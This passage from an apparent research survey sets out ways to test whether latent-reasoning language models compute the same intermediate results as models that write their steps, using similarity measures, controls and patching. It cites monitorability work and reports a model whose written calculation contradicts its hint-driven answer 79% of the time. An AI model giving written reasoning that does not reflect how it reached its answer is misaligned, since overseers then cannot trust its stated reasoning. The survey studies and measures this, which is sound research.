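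Ding and colleagues then combined both demands in a single number. For a large set of networks, they measured how far each one's accuracy fell below the best network's, and computed the rank correlation between that gap and the measured distance. A good measure should give a high correlation.

| What varied between the networks | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
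| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent, but no measure did well on the last two tests. The numerical result is a reason for caution in studies of latent reasoning, which mostly use arithmetic, although this test concerned numbers in sentences rather than multi-step calculation.

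The HANS result complicates the idea of specificity, because a measure that ignored every difference between seeds would miss some that matter. HANS is designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues in the wording, and models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed scored from 0% to nearly 60% on it. Two seeds of one model can therefore work in importantly different ways. The hidden states in this comparison came from ordinary sentences, so distances between hidden states on ordinary inputs can carry some information about shortcuts that only unusual inputs expose.

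### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven data sets of text, images and graphs. Two of the benchmark's six tests check whether similarity scores fall as two models' accuracies, or their individual answers, diverge. Three tests use groups of models trained in different ways, and check whether models from the same group score as more similar than models from different groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how often a shortcut reveals the label, or how heavily the training inputs are altered. The last test checks whether layers of one network score as less similar the farther apart they are.

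No measure in the benchmark was best for all three kinds of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of an input's nearest neighbors are the same in both networks, ranked first for images. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half for all three, and RSA did not stand out.

The shortcut test is the most relevant to latent reasoning. For text, Klabunde and colleagues added a token to each training example that matched the correct label always, most of the time, or no more often than chance. They then compared the models on examples where this token was random. A score of 1 means every pair from the same group was more similar than every pair from different groups. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so an uninformative measure would score about 0.29.

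| Measure | BERT, sentiment | BERT, inference | SmolLM2, sentiment | SmolLM2, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| RSA | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The scores for SmolLM2 are encouraging because it has 1.7 billion parameters and generates text from left to right, as latent reasoners do. But all the SmolLM2 models started from one pretrained network, while the BERT models started from several, and differences between those networks may have hidden the effect of the shortcut in BERT. A comparison of hidden and written reasoning should therefore start both models from the same weights where possible.

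Apart from the test on layers, the ReSi benchmark uses only the last hidden layer, so success on it doesn't guarantee success at earlier layers. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) explains that the last hidden layer feeds the classifier directly, which ties the comparison to the model's behavior. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns.

Other evaluations test whether a measure can separate families of models. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that RSA did this better than flexible linear maps, and *Measuring the Measures* (2025) likewise found that stricter measures separated families more clearly. *Measuring the Measures* acknowledges that its standard, that models of one family should cluster together, is a human intuition. This is also the wrong standard for a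 claim about causal dependence, because such a claim can hold even if the two models use different coordinates.

### Positive controls for latent reasoners

A positive control is a pair of models that should pass the test. Two text models trained from different seeds are the simplest choice, and their scores show how much ordinary variation to expect. Given the HANS result, it is safer to use several seeds and to confirm by patching that each model uses the written intermediate results.

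A latent reasoner trained on each step makes a closer comparison. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, developed such a method after finding that Coconut could collapse when they gave it more latent thoughts. In one failed model, accuracy dropped to 12.5%, and the latent thoughts encoded mostly numbers and had almost lost the operators. SIM-CoT adds a second language model, the decoder, which sees only the latent thought $z_k$ and must write out the $k$-th step $s_k$ of the solution:

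$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_{\text{decoder}}(s_k \mid z_k)$$

The error signal passes through the decoder into the latent thoughts. After training, the model runs without the decoder. Training this way raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, compared with 42.7% for written reasoning.

SIM-CoT's loss encourages the latent thoughts to hold the same information as the written steps, but it doesn't require the main model to compute the intermediate results itself or use them in the answer. The decoder learns to predict each token of a step from the correct tokens before it, so it can work out the 13 in "3 × 4 + 1 = 13" from the text on the left. The next latent thought has to let the decoder write "13 × 6 + 1", but a decoder with the same architecture as the main model might compute 13 from a stored 3 and 4.

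Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested how much such models depend on their latent thoughts by adding strong random noise to them just before the answer. For the text model, they added it to the last token of the written reasoning. They also tested CoLaR, which trains each latent step to match an average over several written tokens. The results for Llama-3.2-1B were:

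| Training method | GSM8K, before and after noise | ProsQA, before and after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0%, 20.6% | 99.4%, 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6%, 27.5% | 100%, 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0%, 10.1% | 100%, 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2%, 3.3% | 98.2%, 60.9% |
| Writes its steps | 61.7%, 0.03% | 90.6%, 0.4% |

SIM-CoT's score on ProsQA stayed high under the noise, so it doesn't need its latent thoughts there, even though its training supervised every step. The drops in other scores are harder to interpret because the noise was about 100 times as large as a typical latent thought, and it may have broken the models instead of just removing information. The text model fell to 0.03% on GSM8K although its earlier steps were still readable, far below the 28.8% that Wei and colleagues measured for the same base model trained to answer directly.

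SIM-CoT trained on GSM8K is therefore a reasonable positive control, provided that patching confirms it uses its steps. It is less suitable outside arithmetic. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* reports that when SIM-CoT was trained on commonsense questions, its decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every latent thought.

The best available positive control for interventions is the small CODI model that Liang and Pan trained on two updates, because their patching experiments show that the model uses $s_2$.

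### Negative controls

A negative control should fail the test. Untrained networks and shuffled problems are the simplest choices, but neither is demanding, since both could fail a test that two competent models would still pass despite reasoning in different ways.

A harder negative control is a model trained on data where a shortcut suffices. Cui and colleagues' results suggest using SIM-CoT on ProsQA, which is trained by the same method as the positive control but hardly needs its latent thoughts. For a more exact version, an investigator could train a model on the modulo-50 task using only problems whose last input is a multiple of 10, where the remainder of $s_2$ after division by 5 is enough to find the answer. For the inputs 3, 4 and 10, such a model could store 3 instead of 13, though the investigator would have to check that it does.

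Researchers can use hints to test a measure on a single model as it learns a shortcut. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* fine-tuned several models to exploit a hint, a sentence in the question that suggested the correct answer. With the hint, CODI's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 30.7% before this training to 94.5% after it. Without the hint, its accuracy barely changed, from 55.5% to 54.4%. Versions of each model saved throughout this training rely on the hint to different degrees, and a useful measure should detect those differences.

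Their text model also sometimes writes steps that don't determine its answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the new answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. A probe or a similarity score could well find the intermediate results in these runs, but replacing them should have little effect on the answer, so a procedure that reports causal dependence here is giving a false positive.

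Each control needs several training runs. Suppose an investigator trains equal numbers of models on ordinary and shortcut data, then tests whether a measure sorts them into the right two groups. With three models of each kind, there are ten ways to divide the six equally, so a meaningless measure would succeed by chance one time in ten. With five of each kind, the chance falls to one in 126.

### A test in seven steps

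The following sequence combines methods from the studies discussed so far. It is not an established standard, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have carried out all of it on a latent reasoner.

1. **Fix the claim.** Decide which sense of "the same computation" is at stake, and choose the explicit counterpart, layers, positions and permitted maps before seeing any scores. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues stresses the need to decide which transformations leave two representations equivalent, since that determines which measures are suitable. Making these choices late invites trouble: *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* cites a brain-imaging exercise in which 70 teams analyzed the same data in 70 different ways and reported different results.
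2. **Choose the problems.** They need known intermediate results and at least two valid routes that predict different ones, like the written and closed-form routes on the modulo-50 task.
3. **Run the controls.** If the measure can't separate the positive controls from the shortcut models, its score for the latent reasoner is uninterpretable.
4. **Measure the geometry.** Use debiased CKA, and add Procrustes distance because it is more sensitive to directions with little variance. Compare both with their values on shuffled problems, and report where the latent reasoner falls between the positive and negative controls.
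5. **Stitch early.** Feed the text model a latent thought from before the answer is readable, and give the two models different last inputs so that a copied answer is recognizable.
6. **Intervene on every intermediate result.** Predict the new answer in advance, and apply the same interventions to the text model. Zeroing one latent thought at a time, as in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, can suggest where to patch. If single patches fail, replace the value at all the positions that hold it.
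7. **Separate the written route from the shortcut.** Use problems on which the two give different answers. For 3, 4 and 6, the written route gives 29, but a model that kept only the remainder 3 would answer 3 × 6 + 1 = 19. The training data must include enough problems of this kind for the model to have learned the operation, or a wrong answer could just reflect unfamiliar input.

The sequence runs roughly from the least demanding measurements to the most demanding. A failed control in step 3 is a reason to stop, or at least to change the measure. Testing can continue after a low CKA score in step 4, because two models can take the same reasoning steps with different geometry.

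### Reading the combinations

In the table below, a "high" score is close to the positive controls' scores and clearly above the negative controls' scores. An intervention succeeds if it produces the answer predicted in advance. The table applies only if the same procedure worked on the positive controls.

| CKA | Stitch | Interventions | Answers in step 7 | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
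| High | Works | Succeed | Written route | Both models use the same intermediate results on these problems |
| High | Works | Fail | Written route | The latent reasoner holds the values but doesn't use them, or uses copies elsewhere |
| High | Fails | Fail | Either | The similarity comes from the question or other high-variance information |
| Low | Works | Succeed | Written route | Both models take the same steps but store the results in different formats |
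| Low | Fails | Fail | Written route | The latent reasoner takes another valid route, or the values are in places the test didn't cover |
| Low | Fails | Fail | Shortcut | The latent reasoner relies on the shortcut |
| Either | Works | Succeed on ordinary problems | Shortcut | The latent reasoner follows the written route on some problems and the shortcut on others |

Chang and colleagues reported high CKA without controls but found that exchanging latent thoughts rarely changed the answer. Their results are closest to the second or third row. Without a stitch, they can't show whether the model stores values it doesn't use or whether the similarity has little to do with the steps.

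Liang and Pan's results on two updates fit either the first or the fourth row, depending on a CKA score that nobody has measured. Both rows lead to the same conclusion about the steps, so interventions are the best choice for an investigator who can make only one of the internal measurements.

Much of the test could begin without new training, because Llama-3.2-1B versions of CODI and SIM-CoT are already available. If a commercial model's hidden states are private, outside researchers could carry out only step 7, which needs just the model's answers.
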